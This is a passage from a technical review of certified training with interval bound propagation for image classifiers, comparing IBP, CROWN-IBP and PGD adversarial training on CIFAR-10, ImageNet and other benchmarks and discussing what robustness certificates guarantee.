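| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 60.78% | 44.81% | 71.09% | 53.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 41.57% | 29.19% | 44.73% | 32.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 31.12% | 21.09% | 33.94% | 23.20% |

CROWN-IBP improved both accuracies in every row. The largest gain is at 2/255, where Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout training and also used the linear bound for the final check, so that row compares two verifiers as well as two training methods. In the other rows, the finished networks in both columns rely on interval bounds, and the gain comes from the better start to training.

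CROWN-IBP was also less sensitive to the schedule. Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized designs on each dataset with ramps of different lengths. When the ramp was short and the loss contained no clean term, IBP failed to converge on some of the designs. CROWN-IBP did better at every ramp length, but its best results on CIFAR-10 still took 3,200 epochs.

### A short warm-up

Shi and colleagues kept IBP's own bounds but changed the network and its starting weights. They first drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2π)/n. The weights then have an average absolute value of 2/n, which makes the gain exactly 1, by the formula for the gain, so the average width stays the same from layer to layer.

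The second problem they identified develops during training. A ReLU that is inactive for the whole box always returns zero, so its output range has no width. Training on interval bounds therefore tends to push units into this state. Too many inactive units block gradients and reduce the network's capacity to tell images apart. The imbalance toward inactive units gets worse when the ramp is shorter.

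Batch normalisation, a standard technique, reduces the imbalance between active and inactive units. It shifts and rescales each unit's values so that their mean and variance over a batch of training images stay stable. Shi and colleagues apply it after every convolutional and fully connected layer, before the ReLU, and calculate the shift and scale from the unmodified images. This centres the ranges around zero, so the units are more evenly split between active and inactive. Earlier certified networks used batch normalisation in only some layers or not at all.

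They also add two penalties to the loss during the ramp. One applies when the average width in a hidden layer exceeds the width at the input by more than a set tolerance. The other applies when active and inactive units contribute very unequally to a layer's mean or variance. Both penalties fade out as ε approaches its final value, leaving only the worst-case loss.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Shi and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network for 160 epochs: one at ε = 0, 80 with ε rising and 79 at the full radius. Averaged over five runs, it reached 48.28% clean and 34.42% certified accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, CROWN-IBP's best certified accuracy was 33.06%, with 45.98% clean accuracy, after 3,200 epochs. Shi and colleagues reported that their run took about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 45 processor-hours for the earlier IBP schedule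 and 101 for CROWN-IBP's. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, they reached 17.64% certified accuracy at 1/255 in 80 epochs. The previous best was 15.86%, after 800 epochs.

They then removed the changes one at a time, keeping the 160-epoch schedule on CIFAR-10.

| Configuration | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP, no batch normalisation | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| Batch normalisation in convolutional layers only | 42.79% | 30.79% |
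| Batch normalisation in every layer | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| The same, with the new starting weights | 45.41% | 32.37% |
| The same, with both penalties but the old starting weights | 47.55% | 33.66% |
| All changes together | 48.28% | 34.42% |

Batch normalisation made the largest difference, but only once it included the fully connected layer that earlier networks had left out. The new starting weights slightly lowered both accuracies when used alone but raised them when combined with the penalties. Shi and colleagues suggest that these weights also reduce the variation in the outputs, which may hurt training early in the ramp, when it is still close to ordinary training. They found more benefit in deeper networks, where the widths can grow over more layers.

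### What is still in use

Shi and colleagues' changes have become standard. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) introduced a common software library for comparing certified training methods. Every method in it that uses interval bounds initialises its weights as Shi and colleagues did, normalises every layer and adds a penalty during the ramp. Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe the penalties as part of all state-of-the-art methods. Training still raises ε gradually from zero, though over tens of epochs instead of more than a thousand, and can still use a training radius larger than the test radius.

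Later work judged the schedules for κ and β unnecessary, although Kaulen and colleagues included them in their search for better settings. Researchers still use CROWN-IBP for comparison, usually with loss fusion, a later shortcut that bounds the loss directly and so avoids a separate calculation for each class.

CROWN-IBP no longer has a general advantage over IBP. Mao and colleagues retuned both methods using the same network design, changes from Shi and colleagues, and complete verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP reached 35.28% certified accuracy and CROWN-IBP 32.59%, with almost equal clean accuracies of 48.51% and 48.25%. At this radius, better initialization for plain IBP had improved results more than CROWN-IBP's tighter bound. CROWN-IBP was still slightly ahead at 2/255, with 57.11% certified accuracy against 55.99%, and it led on TinyImageNet at 1/255 by 22.14% to 19.82%.

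Mao and colleagues also found mistakes in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation. Some split a large batch into parts to save memory and normalised each part separately, which made the statistics less reliable. Others normalised differently for the clean loss and the robust loss within one training step, so they computed the two losses on slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues' library sets the statistics once per batch and uses them for both losses.

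## Interval training compared with PGD adversarial training

Adversarial training with PGD does not prove that a network is robust, but its networks may still be more robust than those trained with IBP. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with ordinary training, with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training (seven PGD steps per update), and with IBP. They then attacked the networks with 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts. Their PGD accuracies below are for this attack unless stated otherwise. IBP was faster than adversarial training. On a small MNIST network, one epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with adversarial training.

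### The ImageNet test

Gowal and colleagues used IBP to train a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and knew of no earlier proof of robustness for a network trained on it. They shrank the photographs to 64×64 pixels and gave the network 56×56 crops. The radius was 1/255, so each pixel value could move by one grey level. The network was a WideResNet-10-10, which is ten layers deep and ten times wider than usual, with 8 million weights. It had 1.8 million hidden units, nearly eight times as many as the largest network they used on smaller datasets. Training took 160 epochs, and ε rose gradually during half of the 200,000 steps.

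| Training method | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.16% | 0% | none |
| Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 48.48% | 29.97% | none |
| IBP | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

A network that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust but classifies only 0.1% of the images correctly. The IBP network's certified accuracy is 61 times that, so its certified robustness is not trivial. But IBP reduced clean accuracy by 35 percentage points, while adversarial training reduced it by less than three. The IBP network classified fewer unmodified images correctly than the adversarially trained network classified under attack. Gowal and colleagues conceded that their results fell far short of the 83.9% clean accuracy that larger, non-robust networks had already reached.

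"None" in the last column means that no robustness was proven, though the network may still have some. A complete solver was too slow for a network of this size, so the certificates relied on interval bounds alone, which prove almost nothing about a network that was not trained with them. A PGD figure is only an upper limit, so the adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 29.97%. The IBP network's is between 6.13% and 9.12%.

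These ranges overlap, so the test does not prove which network is more robust. But for the IBP network to be ahead, the other network's true robust accuracy would have to be below 9.12%. PGD would then have missed successful attacks on at least 21% of the test images, or about 70% of those where it found none. That is possible but seems unlikely with 2,000 steps per image. The test also covers only one network design and one radius, and later methods have raised the certified figure.

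### The smaller datasets

Gowal and colleagues made the same comparison on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with three sizes of network. The table shows the best network for each method, judged by certified accuracy for IBP and by PGD accuracy for adversarial training, which gave no certificates.

| Dataset | Radius ε | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: PGD | IBP: clean | IBP: PGD | IBP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
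| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.41% | 98.66% | 98.94% | 97.89% | 97.77% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.30% | 97.61% | 98.34% | 96.10% | 95.52% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.30% | 96.27% | 98.34% | 93.88% | 91.95% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 99.30% | 94.48% | 98.34% | 89.66% | 85.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 84.46% | 57.99% | 70.16% | 54.91% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 79.67% | 24.05% | 49.49% | 34.77% | 32.04% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 93.82% | 70.94% | 85.18% | 67.54% | 62.40% |

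On MNIST, interval training gives at most one percentage point lower accuracy on unmodified images than PGD adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the gap is 14 points at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and 30 points at 8/255. At 2/255, adversarial training was slightly more accurate on unmodified images than ordinary training, which reached 83.34%.

The adversarially trained network has the higher PGD accuracy in every row except CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Whether it is also more robust depends on how much PGD accuracy overstates each network's robustness. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, the adversarially trained network leads by 4.8 points. Tjeng and colleagues, using other networks and a different PGD attack, found that PGD accuracy overstated robustness by almost ten points at that radius, so the interval-trained network could be the more robust one. At ε = 0.1, the lead is 0.8 points and they found an overstatement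 of only about a quarter of a point, so the adversarially trained network is probably more robust.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the IBP network is certainly more robust than the PGD-trained one, because its certified accuracy (32.04%) is higher than the PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack (24.05%).

The result is weaker evidence about the training methods. Gowal and colleagues warn that it holds only for the limited range of network sizes they tried. Mądry and colleagues had published a larger network with 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% accuracy against 20 PGD steps from one start. The IBP network had 39.9% accuracy against the same attack, and its training had included the extra PGD loss mentioned earlier.

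The schedule may also have put adversarial training at a disadvantage. Gowal and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for both adversarial training and IBP, and on CIFAR-10 it ran for 3,200 epochs. Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but not on new ones. Gowal and colleagues suspected that their largest adversarially trained network on MNIST had overfitted, because it did worse than the medium-sized one.

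A later experiment supports this reading. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each method for 160 epochs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training with ten PGD steps reached 40.14% accuracy against a strong set of attacks, while IBP reached 29.43%. With a shorter schedule and no PGD loss in the IBP runs, adversarial training was ahead by almost 11 points.

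### Adversarial training since 2018

Researchers now usually test adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, lists the four as FAB, Square Attack and two versions of PGD. Square Attack uses random search, so it works even where gradients are misleading. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still treats AutoAttack as the most reliable test in wide use. Like PGD accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

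RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by this test. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 networks with ordinary ones. The table lists the most robust network for each dataset, with the best ordinary classifier in the last column.

| Dataset | Radius ε | Clean | AutoAttack | Best ordinary network, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
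| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) set all three records in *MeanSparse*. They took networks that others had trained adversarially and added operators at the activation functions to suppress each feature's variation around its mean. This variation contributes little to ordinary accuracy, but an attacker can exploit it. The operators raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28% and the ImageNet record from 59.56% to 62.12%, so most of the robustness comes from the original adversarial training.

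When Bunzel examined the leaderboard in July 2026, its newest entry was from 2024. Networks not on the leaderboard may have done better since. The training recipe is still in use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a paper from November 2026, studies four ImageNet networks trained with three PGD steps at 4/255.

Robust accuracy on ImageNet has risen greatly since 2018, when Gowal and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 29.97% accuracy at 1/255 on shrunken images. In 2022, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* reported 47.60% against AutoAttack with a transformer, a type of network that had begun to replace convolutional ones. The current record is 62.12% at 4/255, four times the 2018 radius.

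Adversarial training still reduces clean accuracy. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The accuracies of the ordinary networks came from published papers and software collections, so differences in training recipe affect the comparison. By contrast, the IBP network in Gowal and colleagues' 8/255 test had a clean accuracy 34 points below that of their ordinary network. The lowest clean accuracy among the 98 CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard is 44.73%. Zhang and colleagues reported the same figure for CROWN-IBP, and the leaderboard lists a certified network of theirs.

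Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may have a ceiling well below 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted curves for how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with computation and data, and concluded that current techniques would not solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. In a small study, people correctly classified about 90% of images altered by AutoAttack. Most of the images they got wrong had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted.

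The CIFAR-10 record of 75.28% is 40 points above the 35.28% that Mao and colleagues certified with a retuned IBP network at the same radius. Much of this gap probably comes from larger networks and more refined training. When De Palma and colleagues used the same small network for both methods, accuracy under attack differed by 11 points.

### Interval training as a defence against attacks

De Palma and colleagues asked whether certified training could improve accuracy under attack, even when no certificate is needed. They mainly wanted to reduce the computation adversarial training requires. Each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so many researchers use a single step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction given by the gradient's sign, which puts the image at a corner of the box of allowed perturbations.

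One-step training can suddenly fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network stays accurate against FGSM but its accuracy against PGD falls to about zero. A single step finds an adversarial image only if the network is roughly linear in the box, so that the gradient at the starting point is approximately right elsewhere in it. Earlier research had linked catastrophic overfitting to a loss of this local linearity. De Palma and colleagues found that networks trained with several PGD steps, which are more nearly linear in the box, also have a lower interval loss, so they tested whether lowering the interval loss directly would prevent the failure.

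One of their methods, Exp-IBP, multiplies two losses:

loss = (loss on the attacked image)^(1 − α) · (loss from IBP)^α.

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is IBP. A simpler method, ForwAbs, adds a penalty to the attack loss. To compute the penalty, it starts with the width of the pixel ranges, 2ε, and multiplies by the absolute values of each layer's weights in turn, ignoring the ReLUs. Since a ReLU can only narrow a range, the result is at least as large as the width IBP computes. The penalty requires one additional pass through the network, while IBP requires two.

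On CIFAR-10, a PreActResNet18 (a fairly deep network) trained with FGSM alone at radius 8/255 lost its robustness to PGD about halfway through 30 epochs. At 24/255, it had none left by the third epoch. With either kind of interval term added, it kept some robustness at both radii.

De Palma and colleagues also compared the methods on the seven-layer network with the 160-epoch schedule. N-FGSM is FGSM with random noise added first, which makes catastrophic overfitting less likely. The figures in the table are AutoAttack accuracies averaged over five runs, except in the last row.

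| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM (one step) | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| ForwAbs with N-FGSM | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| IBP, certified accuracy | 29.02% | 21.62% | 16.56% | 3.67% |

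IBP did best on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and 24/255, although it uses no attacks during training. At 16/255, its lead over ten-step PGD was within the variation between runs. At 24/255, the lead was clearer, and IBP's average certified accuracy was higher than the average accuracy of PGD-trained networks under attack, so the IBP networks were more robust on average, whatever the attack. Exp-IBP beat five-step PGD at all three CIFAR-10 radii.

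These successes come at radii where every method does badly. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label gets 10% right at any radius, so 16.73% is a modest achievement. Tuning for robustness at such radii also considerably reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, PGD training was clearly ahead.

Network depth also mattered. On the PreActResNet18, the interval methods beat five-step PGD at 24/255 on CIFAR-10 and took less time, but did much worse at 12/255 with the same settings. On a five-layer network, Exp-IBP matched ten-step PGD at 24/255. De Palma and colleagues found that the IBP loss at the start of training was more than ten billion times larger on the PreActResNet18 than on their shallower networks, and they could not use plain IBP on it. Interval training is therefore useful against attacks mainly on shallow networks, easy datasets and large radii,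 while most work on adversarial training concerns deeper networks and smaller radii.

### How much attacks miss

At the radii researchers usually test, the choice is between a higher accuracy that attacks have failed to disprove and a lower one that has been proved. De Palma and colleagues describe the usual view that resistance to a strong set of attacks is enough for many practical uses, but that such networks are doubtful where safety is critical because an unknown attack might exist. The case for preferring the proved figure depends on four claims: attacks can miss failures, a proof covers every attack in the box, real attackers stay in the box, and test results carry over to actual use.

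Besides the misread "eight" and Tjeng and colleagues' exact measurements, there is plenty of evidence that attacks miss failures. *Auto-ART* reports that re-testing more than 50 defended networks with AutoAttack showed many robustness figures to be overstated by more than ten points. *RobustBench* reports that AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original publications in almost all cases. Even TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can produce networks with misleading gradients under some settings.

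For Mao and colleagues' IBP network to be more robust than the CIFAR-10 record holder, AutoAttack would have to have missed successful attacks on roughly 40% of all test images. Errors of that size are possible when a defence hides the gradients that an attack needs. RobustBench tries to exclude such defences by restricting the kinds of network it accepts, and its maintainers invite researchers to design attacks for particular entries. A 40-point error therefore seems unlikely for the leading networks, though no proof rules it out. The larger, unproved figure is the better guide here for choosing the network most likely to withstand attacks, while the proved figure is more useful to someone who needs to know that a particular answer is safe.

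### What a proof covers

Within the box, a sound proof covers every attack, known or unknown, apart from the rounding problems described earlier. But it shows only that the network's answer does not change. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that users will expect more than this. Unlike an experimenter running a test, a system in use has neither the correct label nor an image known to be unaltered. A verifier can still show that the network gives the same answer throughout a box around the image it received, but that image may already be an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues conclude that users cannot tell from a certificate whether anyone has attacked the input.

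A classifier that gives every input the same label has a certificate for every input, but the certificates are useless because the label doesn't depend on the input. Certified accuracy partly avoids this problem because it counts only correct answers, so a constant classifier scores 10% on CIFAR-10. But when a classifier is used on an image whose true label is unknown, a certificate doesn't show whether the prediction is correct.

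The argument is weaker when the attacker's limit is known. Suppose an attacker changes an image x into x′ and moves no pixel value by more than ε. If the network has a certificate of radius ε around x′, then x lies inside the certified box, so the network must give x and x′ the same answer and the attack has failed. An adversarial example can have a certificate only for a radius smaller than the change that produced it. If the attacker had to move some value by eight grey levels, the example could have a certificate for three levels but not for eight.

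Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot change a certified answer, but they object that the answer may still be wrong. If it is, the network would have made the same mistake on the original image. Their objection is strongest when nobody knows how much the attacker can change the image.

They also suggest that the only reliable information in practice is the absence of a certificate, which could be treated as a warning. With IBP, such warnings would often be false alarms, since Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 has no certificate for up to 68% of ordinary test images, and the ImageNet network has none for up to 94%.

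Cullen and colleagues also worry that certificates can help an attacker by showing where adversarial examples cannot be, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. For IBP, this precaution matters mainly when the network's weights are secret, since anyone who has the weights can compute the bounds.

### Attackers outside the box

The claim that real attackers stay in the box is the weakest of the four. An attacker needs only one successful image, and can choose a kind of change that the defender has not certified against. Cullen and colleagues give rotations and shifts as examples, and point out that a guarantee under one measure of distance may be of little use under another.

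The ε-box and the set of changes allowed by RobustBench's Euclidean test for CIFAR-10 each contain changes that the other does not. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 also covers every change whose Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is at most 8/255, or about 0.03. But the RobustBench test allows a length of 0.5, about sixteen times as much. Within that limit, an attacker could change a single pixel value by 127 grey levels, while the box allows only eight. Moving all 3,072 values by eight levels stays within the box but gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, well over the test's limit.

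Some image changes within the permitted radius should change the network's answer. In the *Adversarial Robustness Limits* study, people could no longer match some images to their labels, and all of those images were within that radius. A network certified at such an image keeps an answer that a person would reject.

These problems affect adversarial training too, because it trains and tests on the same boxes. They make both figures less useful and don't directly favour the unproved one. RobustBench defends research on such boxes by citing studies in which training for them also helped against kinds of change that the network had not seen. If that benefit matters most, a certificate for the box adds little, and a network with much lower clean accuracy starts at a disadvantage against attacks outside that box.

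### From test images to real use

Both kinds of figure are averages over a set of test images. The 6.13% on ImageNet means 613 proofs for a validation set of 10,000 images, and none of these proofs applies to a new photograph. For new photographs of the same kind, chance would shift the result by only about half a point, but photographs in use may be of a different kind. Cullen and colleagues point out that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lack the variety of real data and that the way images are collected can introduce geographic and cultural biases. The ranking of certification methods may also change from one dataset to another.

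Adversarial training has the same difficulty, but a certified network can compute a certificate for each new image in two passes, without the correct label. Attacking each new image would never prove that the network's answer was safe.

Cullen and colleagues also worry about how people will understand the word "guarantee". A company that believes its network is certified may neglect other protections, including those against threats the certificates do not cover, such as hidden triggers planted during training or theft of the model. They call the likely result "security theater". They consider the objections that a partial guarantee still improves security, and that the methods are currently meant for technical users, who can be expected to know the limits. They answer that even technical users need to understand those limits, and that other people in an organisation may misread the certificates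 and become complacent.

The first reply is correct if certification has no drawbacks, and the argument against it depends on how people behave. Cullen and colleagues give no evidence about users of certified networks and rely on a comparison with privacy guarantees, where researchers have studied users' expectations. Clearer labelling would also address much of their concern. An IBP certificate could include the radius, the distance measure and a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

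### When the certificate is worth the lost accuracy

Certification does have a cost, because an IBP network makes more mistakes when nobody is attacking it. How much this matters depends on how common attacks are. If a share a of all inputs come from attackers who stay in the box, and every mistake is equally bad, then

accuracy in use = (1 − a) · clean accuracy + a · accuracy under attack.

Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test at 8/255 is the most favourable case for IBP, because the IBP network was certainly more robust than the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network is 30.18 points more accurate on clean images. If its accuracy under attack is 24.05% and the IBP network's is the certified 32.04%, the IBP network is 7.99 points more accurate on attacked images. The two networks are then equally accurate overall when 79% of inputs are attacks. Even if attacks always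 defeated the adversarially trained network, almost half of all inputs would have to be attacks for the IBP network to match its overall accuracy. On ImageNet, the same assumption gives a share of at least 78%.

Average accuracy is a poor measure, though, when a single successful attack could do serious harm, or when the system can decline to answer. A system might act only on certified answers and pass every other image to a person. An adversarially trained network without certificates could not be used this way. With the IBP network, the system would act correctly on at least 32% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images, and no attack within the radius could change a certified answer. A certified answer could still be wrong from the start, and certified accuracy does not measure how often that happens.

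## Why networks that interval bounds can certify lose clean accuracy

A network trained with IBP must be robust, and interval bounds must be able to prove that it is. Both requirements can reduce clean accuracy. Many researchers have studied the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy in adversarial training, which targets only robustness. Kaulen and colleagues describe this trade-off as mostly unexplored in certified training.

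### The cost of being robust

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1, and its first feature equals the class in 95% of cases and has the wrong sign in the rest. The other features, say 10,000 of them, are weak. Each is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 for class +1 or −0.03 for class −1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class more than 99% of the time.

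An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. Their average then gives the wrong class more than 99% of the time. The first feature is safe because its two values are far apart, so a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

A classifier can do better on clean examples only by relying on the weak features when the first feature disagrees with them. Such disagreements are rare without an attack, and the first feature is usually wrong when they occur. An attack makes them the normal case, with the first feature usually right. Relying on the weak features in these cases gains at most 5 points of clean accuracy and loses up to 95 points under attack, or 19 points for each point gained. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a share δ of clean examples is misclassified, robust accuracy is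 at most 19δ. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% at most 19%. More training data does not help, because the limit applies to any classifier for this problem.

For real images, the relationship between the two accuracies follows from their definitions:

clean accuracy − true robust accuracy = share of images that are classified correctly but lie within ε of a decision boundary.

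*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) uses this decomposition to design TRADES, which adds a penalty to the loss when the network's outputs differ between an image and an attacked copy. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation size of about 8/255, increasing the penalty's weight 50-fold raised PGD accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. On MNIST, at a perturbation size of 0.1, the same change raised PGD accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

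This loss may be avoidable on image datasets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between images of different classes. In the CIFAR-10 training set, even the closest pair with different labels differs by 0.212 in some pixel value, almost seven times the radius ε = 8/255. If all possible images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that always picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to current training methods, which produce classifiers that do much worse on new images than on training images. The argument depends on the radius, though. Two MNIST training images with different labels are only 0.737 apart, so their boxes overlap at ε = 0.4 and no classifier can be correct and robust on both.

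A robust classifier can also exist without being learnable from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for specially constructed two-class problems. For any training set size, it gives a family of problems that are easy to learn accurately and that each have a perfectly robust classifier. Yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the family, barely better than guessing. It remains unclear how much of the accuracy loss on real images better training could remove.

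### A rough split of the loss

Training the same network in three ways can separate the two losses in accuracy. Mao and colleagues did this in CTBENCH with a seven-layer convolutional network. The last two columns show accuracy under strong attacks.

| Dataset | Radius ε | Ordinary: clean | PGD-trained: clean | IBP-trained: clean | PGD-trained: attacked | IBP-trained: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
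| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.54% | 93.83% | 94.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 67.49% | 72.41% | 56.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 48.51% | 35.93% | 35.48% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 26.77% | 33.16% | 19.84% |

The drop in clean accuracy from ordinary to PGD training can be read as the loss from robustness, and the further drop from PGD to IBP as the loss from making robustness provable by intervals. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the first drop is 2.6 points and the second is 21.2. At 8/255, they are 12.6 and 30.2 points. On TinyImageNet, the second drop accounts for almost the whole loss.

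This split is only rough because the PGD-trained and IBP-trained networks are not equally robust. At 8/255, the IBP network's true robust accuracy must lie between its certified accuracy of 35.28% and the 35.48% in the table, while the PGD network's could be anywhere from 0% to 35.93%. Mao and colleagues ran a complete verifier on the PGD network for ten test images, with up to 1,000 seconds for each, and certified none. If the PGD network is in fact much less robust, some of the 30-point loss in accuracy is due to the IBP network's additional robustness. At 2/255, the error could go the other way. The PGD network may be much more robust than the IBP network. If so, a network only as robust as the IBP one could be even more accurate than 88.67%, and the loss due to intervals would be more than 21 points.

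The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the training settings. Kaulen and colleagues point out that Mao and colleagues' tuning often favoured certified accuracy and, on some benchmarks, markedly reduced clean accuracy. Such tuning makes interval training appear to lose more clean accuracy than it has to.

Comparing two certified networks gives a firmer figure. Mao and colleagues also trained the network with MTL-IBP, which uses a weighted average of the PGD and IBP losses. At 2/255, it had 78.82% clean and 64.41% certified accuracy. The IBP network's true robust accuracy is at most 56.10%, so the MTL-IBP network is certainly more robust, and it is also 11.3 points more accurate on clean images. At least that much of the IBP network's loss in clean accuracy was therefore unnecessary for its robustness. At 8/255, MTL-IBP was 5.8 points more accurate than IBP with almost the same robustness.

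### Tightness in a linear network

Mao, Müller and colleagues, in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, trace the interval cost to the cancellations that IBP ignores. They begin with linear networks, which have no ReLUs. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by W₁ and then by W₂, so it is equivalent to a single layer with the matrix W₂W₁. If ε is a vector with the perturbation radius in every entry, the radii of the output ranges are

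true radius = |W₂W₁| ε and IBP radius = |W₂| |W₁| ε.

The true radius is calculated by taking absolute values after multiplying the weight matrices, so positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, which prevents this cancellation. The tightness τ is the true radius divided by the IBP radius. In the two-pixel example, W₂W₁ = [[2, 0], [0, 2]] and |W₂| |W₁| = [[2, 2], [2, 2]]. Each row sums to 2 in the first matrix and 4 in the second, so τ = 2/4 = 0.5, as found earlier.

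Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum over the paths from one input to one output. There is one path through each hidden unit, and it contributes the product of its two weights. In the example, the pixel x₂ reaches the true class's score through h₁ with a product of 1 and through h₂ with a product of −1. These cancel, so x₂ has no influence on the score. The IBP radius adds the absolute values of the products, as if x₂ had a weight of 2.

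### When interval bounds are exact

The absolute value of a sum equals the sum of the absolute values only if no terms have opposite signs. IBP is therefore exact for every input box if and only if, for each input and output, the products of the weights along all connecting paths have the same sign or are zero. Mao, Müller and colleagues call such a network propagation invariant. A network without negative weights meets this condition, but earlier research found that such networks perform much worse. The condition is weaker than a ban on negative weights, because paths that include negative weights can still have products with the same sign.

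This condition is still very restrictive. In a network without zero weights, four paths connect any two inputs to any two outputs through a given hidden unit. These paths use each of four weights twice, so the product of the four path products is a square and therefore positive. If the bounds are exact, every path has the same sign as the total effect of its input on its output. The product of the four total effects must then also be positive, so the signs of any three determine the sign of the fourth.

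In a network with d inputs and d outputs, the signs in one row and one column of W₂W₁ determine all the others. So only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely, or 19 of 100 when d = 10.

For a classifier, this means the classes fall into at most two groups. Any input that raises the score of one class raises the scores of all classes in its group and lowers all scores in the other group. Suppose one bright pixel is evidence for both "cat" and "dog", while another is for "cat" and against "dog". An ordinary linear network can learn both effects, but a network with exact bounds and no zero weights cannot learn both and has to separate cats from dogs by how strongly each pixel affects the two scores.

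A network can avoid this restriction by setting some weights to zero. If the hidden layer has one unit per input and each unit copies its input, only one path connects each input to each output. The next layer can then compute any linear function with exact bounds, but the hidden layer does nothing useful. The restriction matters when hidden units combine several inputs and several outputs use the same units, which is how networks normally build and reuse features. It gets stricter with more layers. With two hidden layers of 500 units each, 250,000 paths connect each input to each output, and the signs along all of them have to agree.

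### Tightness before and after training

Random starting weights are far from meeting this condition. If a hidden layer has n units, n paths connect each input to each output, and their products have random signs. Their sum typically grows in proportion to √n because most of it cancels, while the sum of their sizes grows in proportion to n. For normally distributed weights with mean zero, Mao, Müller and colleagues calculate the ratio of the average true radius to the average IBP radius as

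τ(n) = √π · Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n · Γ(n/2)) ≈ √(π/(2n)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For 500 units, this gives about 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide. In a ReLU network, about half of the units are inactive at the start, which leaves fewer paths to cancel and raises the figure by a factor of about √2, to 0.08.

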